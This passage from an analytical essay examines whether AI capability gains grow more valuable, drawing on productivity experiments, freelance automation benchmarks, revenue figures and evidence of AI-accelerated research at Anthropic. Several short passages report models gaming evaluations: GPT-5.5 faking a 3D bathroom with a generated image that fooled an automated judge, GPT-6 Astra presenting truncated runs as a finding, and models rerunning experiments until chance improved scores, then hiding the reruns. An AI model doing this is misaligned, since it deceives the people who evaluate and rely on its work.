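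Value can also be convex in what economists call superstar markets, where the winner takes most of the reward. Lewis uses the footballer Zinedine Zidane as an example. The greatest players are only a little better than typical professionals on measurable traits such as running speed, but they can earn orders of magnitude more. An AI slightly better than its rivals at trading stocks or finding security flaws could similarly capture most of the profit. But much of that profit comes from the rivals, so a developer's income can be convex in capability even when the benefit to society isn't.

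Lewis also points out that the value of reliability depends on the use. An autopilot may be useless unless it is nearly perfect, but even a low success rate at making scientific breakthroughs could be transformative. Much of the value from breakthroughs could therefore arrive well before AI reliably matches experts.

### Bottlenecks, falling prices and "good enough"

The main argument for flattening is that the steps AI can't do limit the gain from the steps it can. The economist Charles Jones, among others, argues that growth depends on essential tasks that are hard to improve. Suppose AI does half the work in a project. Doing that half twice as fast cuts the total time by 25%, ten times as fast by 45%, and instantly by 50%.

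Bottlenecks instead make each capability gain worth more than the last if more compute lets AI do the remaining steps. If AI does its share of the work instantly, the project runs twice as fast when that share is 50%, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The value of the next tenfold increase in compute therefore depends on whether it makes models better at work they already do or lets them take over new work.

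Some steps may be impossible to automate with any amount of compute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, which is work that must grow without limit, either in amount or in the value of an extra unit, as output does. In the model, human work can persist when compute is limited because automating a physical task costs too much. Even with unlimited compute, human work persists if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost.

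In these models, the strength of bottlenecks is mostly an assumption. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the economic effects of AI, uses a single fixed number for how well AI work can substitute for human work, a simplification its creators acknowledge. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns from data produced along the way. In that model, even when the economy eventually automates everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks only as a power law in time. But growth can still be explosive once the economy reinvests its output, so the slow decline in human tasks doesn't by itself keep the gains small.

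Falling prices can also limit how much value rises. If AI cuts the cost of a legal memo from $300 to $3, people will order many more memos, but the extra ones are memos nobody thought worth $300. This limit may be some way off. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated in spring 2026 that all the world's AI compute could do the work of only about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. AI could do an hour's worth of coding for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. The price of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, had just risen by 30% in four months. One would expect this if demand for AI work was outrunning supply, though four months is a short period.

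For many uses, current models are already good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that Fable 5.2 isn't noticeably better than the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for hard, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks, so they built their benchmark around fields where they think better models matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. The value of further gains may increasingly depend on a few such fields. There, each further gain could be worth more than the last, even as most users stop noticing improvements.

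### What happens when professionals use better models

Only a few experiments have measured how much more useful a model becomes with more training compute. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, each using one of 13 models or no AI. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute made the translators 12.3% faster, raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and increased their earnings per minute by 16.1%. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, which suggests that those models were less useful to people who were already good at the job.

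Merali (2025) ran a larger experiment under the same title, with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and analyzing an experiment. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 if expert graders gave their work at least 5 out of 7.

A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time per task. This is weak evidence, because a result at least that large would turn up about 31% of the time if compute had no effect. The trend over time was clearer. Each year of newer models cut task time by about 8%, though that also includes better algorithms. The experiment's data are too noisy to show whether the time saved per tenfold increase in compute grows or shrinks.

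On analytical tasks that needed no outside tools, Merali also graded the quality of answers that the models produced alone. These grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they used. People using AI improved the answers of weaker models but made those of the strongest models worse.

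More compute therefore steadily improved the AI's own work but did not improve the work people submitted with its help. Merali suggests that users settle for a fixed standard of work, though participants could often have doubled their pay by submitting the best models' answers unchanged. As in the checking example, an employer might get the full value of a better model only by removing the person from the process. But the tasks were short and the participants mostly came from an online recruitment site. Experts working on their own projects might add more.

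Merali projects that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. The projection assumes that AI affects a fixed 19.9% of tasks and that the time those tasks take keeps falling by 8% a year. It therefore leaves out AI becoming able to do new tasks, which is the main source of convexity, and any bottlenecks in the other 80% of tasks.

Help from a model that isn't quite good enough can even harm experts. In a randomized trial METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on software projects they knew well. They took about 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Todd cites the study as a reason to distrust what researchers at AI companies say about their own productivity. The tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that a capability gain can have no value, or negative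 value, to an expert who must still check and repair the output.

### Can AI deliver finished work?

Other tests measure whether AI can do a job alone, well enough for someone to accept the result. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI output with professionals' work. It selects fields by their share of the economy, which Kan and colleagues consider a mistake because AI's impact is uneven. Such comparisons measure how often AI matches an expert, but not how much its failures cost. In the example above, an AI that matches the expert on nine jobs out of ten could save 70 per job if its work is checked, but nothing if it isn't.

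Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators count a project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

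When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, the highest rate as of July 2026. Some of this acceleration is expected near the bottom of an S-curve. On a logistic curve, going from 2.5% to 15.8% takes the same gain in ability as going from 27% to 73%. The newest models also had better software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized their work, so more inference compute contributed to the rise.

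Much of this progress may not have saved clients any money yet. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. At that limit and a 15.8% success rate, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the $600 average price, before the cost of checking it. The AI would break even at a success rate of 25%, again before checking. Many projects cost less than the limit, and a client could assign AI only the projects that suit it, so some uses are surely worthwhile already. But across the whole set, a rise from 25% to 40% could be worth far more than the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%.

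Checking may also become harder as AI work looks better. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that was accurate on older models but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. In the earlier example, raising the cost of a check from 20 to 40 would lower the saving on every checked job by 20.

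Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, October 2026). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the standards that Epoch AI sets for its employees. All the work would still have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

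One of Astra's mistakes shows how skipping checks can mislead readers who trust a report. In a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

Hong and colleagues expect AI to have much more economic impact once it meets the full employee standard, because people can then hand over whole tasks. This has already happened with simple charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, so the researchers dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard.

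These results support the idea that value increases in steps, though they come from a few tasks at one organization. They don't show how much compute the next step requires. The 65% score doesn't show this either, because the models may have met the easier standards first.

### Does revenue show rising value?

Unlike benchmarks, revenue measures what customers will pay. Todd calls it his favorite "benchmark" because it's the hardest to game. By his figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Ord notes in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that if financial returns grew faster than the resources used, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

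But total revenue can accelerate without any company growing faster than before. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If OpenAI starts with ten times Anthropic's revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Some of Anthropic's growth also came from taking market share, which reflects its position relative to OpenAI more than the value of AI.

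Companies can also earn more by selling more of the same product. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Selling all of that capacity at an unchanged price would increase revenue 4.6-fold, even if each unit of AI work were no more valuable than before. New customers raise revenue in the same way. Better models probably attract some of those customers, so one can't cleanly separate the effects of adoption and capability on revenue.

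Revenue also needs to be compared with compute spending, which Epoch AI estimates is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

| Company | Yearly growth in revenue | Yearly growth in compute spending | Yearly growth in revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10-fold | 4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| OpenAI | 3- to 4-fold | 3-fold | 1- to 1.3-fold |

Anthropic's returns to spending appear to grow strongly, while OpenAI's appear roughly constant. The comparison is loose because the revenue estimates date from spring 2026 and the spending estimates from November. The spending estimates also cover both training and running models, and a company can earn more from the same training run by finding more customers.

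Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the first quarter of 2026, when it tripled, an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd doubts that the company can keep this up, because there isn't enough compute available and it can raise prices only so far.

Prices are also a poor guide to the value of capability, because they can fall as models improve. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, although the newer model is better and up to 30% faster. Lower costs and competition probably brought the price down, and customers probably kept most of the added value. If so, revenue understates what better models are worth, and it could fail to show gains becoming more valuable near expert level even if they do.

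## Would AI that can do AI research raise the return on compute?

AI companies use their own models for AI research, so a more capable model can help improve the next one. If AI could do this research without people, each gain in capability would help it find better algorithms faster, which would bring further gains. A tenfold increase in compute might then raise capability more than it does now, depending on which compute one counts and on what slows the research down.

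### The threshold argument

While people lead the research, a company can expand it only as fast as it can hire. An AI that could do research unaided would remove this limit, because the company could run more copies of it. If those copies found an algorithm that halved the compute each one needs, the company could run twice as many on the same hardware to look for further improvements.

AI that can do research could make progress accelerate, but only if the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but takes 1.5 times as much research as the doubling before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 (12 × 1.5 / 2), the third about 7 and the fourth about 5. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months. The example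 assumes the AI researchers only become more numerous. Progress would be faster if they also became more capable.

### Effective and physical returns

Faster research affects the return on physical compute, but not the return on effective compute, which already includes the gains from better algorithms.

The return on physical compute depends on how much algorithms improve while physical compute grows tenfold:

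effective orders of magnitude per physical one = 1 + log(yearly growth in efficiency) / log(yearly growth in physical compute)

The table starts from the older estimate that physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress means two threefold efficiency gains a year, or ninefold growth. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9 index points, as in the LLaMA families.

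| | Physical compute, yearly growth | Efficiency, yearly growth | Effective orders of magnitude per physical one | Points per tenfold increase in physical compute | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4-fold | 3-fold | 1.8 | 16 | 10 |
| Algorithmic progress doubles | 4-fold | 9-fold | 2.6 | 23 | 14 |
| Compute growth halves | 2-fold | 3-fold | 2.6 | 23 | 7 |

A higher return on physical compute is evidence of faster research only if compute keeps growing at about the same rate. As the last row shows, if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the return would rise exactly as much as if research had doubled its pace, even though yearly progress would fall. The return would rise because a tenfold increase in compute would take longer, leaving more time for algorithms to improve.

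### What limits the feedback

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt:

algorithmic progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the labor without adding compute raises progress only 1.46-fold. In the example where each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second doubling would take 12.3 months instead of 9, and the acceleration would disappear. The exponents are assumptions, and more capable researchers might get more out of each experiment, but the example shows that the choice of exponents can determine whether progress accelerates.

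Ideas also get harder to find. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and growth in compute used to make up for this, but at the faster pace they no longer do, so AI has to speed researchers up more and more to sustain the new rate of progress.

The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest, as bottlenecks do in the wider economy. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

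speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast (1 / (0.2 + 0.08)). Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times as fast.

Judgment is one part of AI research that could stay slow. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because it can take a long time to learn whether a research direction was good.

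### What Anthropic's staff and code suggest

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt takes this to mean that AI is as useful as getting four hours of work from every employee each hour. He thought a gain that large was very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the real figure was about 1.55 times.

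Surveys like this are weak evidence. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, it criticized the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. People also misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

By October, staff put the gain from Anthropic's best internal model at about twelvefold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. By the formula above, a twelvefold speed-up is possible only if the work that AI doesn't speed up used to take less than about 8% of people's time.

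Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what the eightfold rise implies for research. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI helps only with coding and that the value of research is

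value ∝ (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times the code then makes researchers √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This estimate barely changes if code and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than this formula assumes. If they substitute poorly, extra code helps little, so researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free up a lot of time for other work. If they substitute well, researchers would switch to coding almost full time, and even a moderate speed-up would produce eight times the code.

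The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If the same function now takes 1.8 times as much code, the gain falls to about 2.1. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought the code might be 1.5 times as long, with about half of it nearly worthless, which would lower the gain to 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

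The table converts these estimates into returns on compute. It uses Greenblatt's exponents with no extra compute for experiments, and assumes that without AI's help, physical compute would grow fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold.

| Estimate | Researchers' speed-up | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress | Points per tenfold increase in physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
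| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 22 |
| Kwa, from code output | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 26 |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 30 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 48 |

Making researchers more productive speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor, because experiments and training runs also need compute, which AI doesn't provide. This may explain why Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain in April but described the effect on its overall progress as well short of a doubling. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take about a sevenfold speed-up for researchers. Cotra estimates four- to ninefold by similar reasoning, and suggests about tenfold after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

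### Can models invent a training method?

The threshold argument requires AI that can make discoveries unaided. To test for this ability, Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked them to develop a new method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude nor GPT had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced this method.

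On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, the part that counted achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. A person would have to check all such work, which would reduce the time saved.

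Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, so the test mainly measured how well they could implement its method. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the method from memory and got the best score, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

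The test covers a single discovery, and Owen and Bye note that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. It is good evidence that the public models of mid-2026 were below the threshold, but it doesn't rule out a large speed-up before AI reaches that point, while people choose the ideas and AI does much of the rest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

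The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was fairly slow, which makes the later rate look more impressive.

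The jump at Mythos Preview accounts for some of the rise. dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The later internal models make it less plausible that there was only a jump, with no lasting change in pace.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. If METR is right about the pace, progress can therefore roughly double in speed before the threshold in the argument is reached.

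Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted material, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement).

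### Does each unit of compute now buy more?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If that's right, Anthropic's models have gained more per tenfold increase in training compute since October 2025 than before. On dprkay's reading of the graph, the index now rises by 29 points a year, which implies that it rose by about 15 a year before. If Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, the gain per tenfold increase went from about 22 points to 41. The growth rate of Anthropic's training compute isn't public, and the lower estimates of the acceleration would make the change much smaller.

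This calculation leaves out compute used for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute too, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling algorithmic progress takes more than seven times the labor if research compute stays the same, but only three times if research compute also triples. In the second case, much of the extra progress would have come from compute that a count of training runs misses, so the return on Anthropic's total compute would have risen less, or perhaps not at all.

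The cause could also be a change of method that had little to do with AI doing research. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't increase until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Anthropic had already released a reasoning model in early 2025, so the delay would still need explaining, perhaps by a later increase in the scale of that training. If this explanation is right, capability per unit of training compute still rose, but as a one-time gain rather than the start of a feedback loop.

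The effect isn't visible across the industry yet. In autumn 2026, record scores on Epoch AI's public index were still rising at about the pace set by reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's faster progress had brought it level with or ahead of its competitors, but hadn't clearly steepened the overall trend. However, the index doesn't include the unreleased models that METR's estimate is partly based on.
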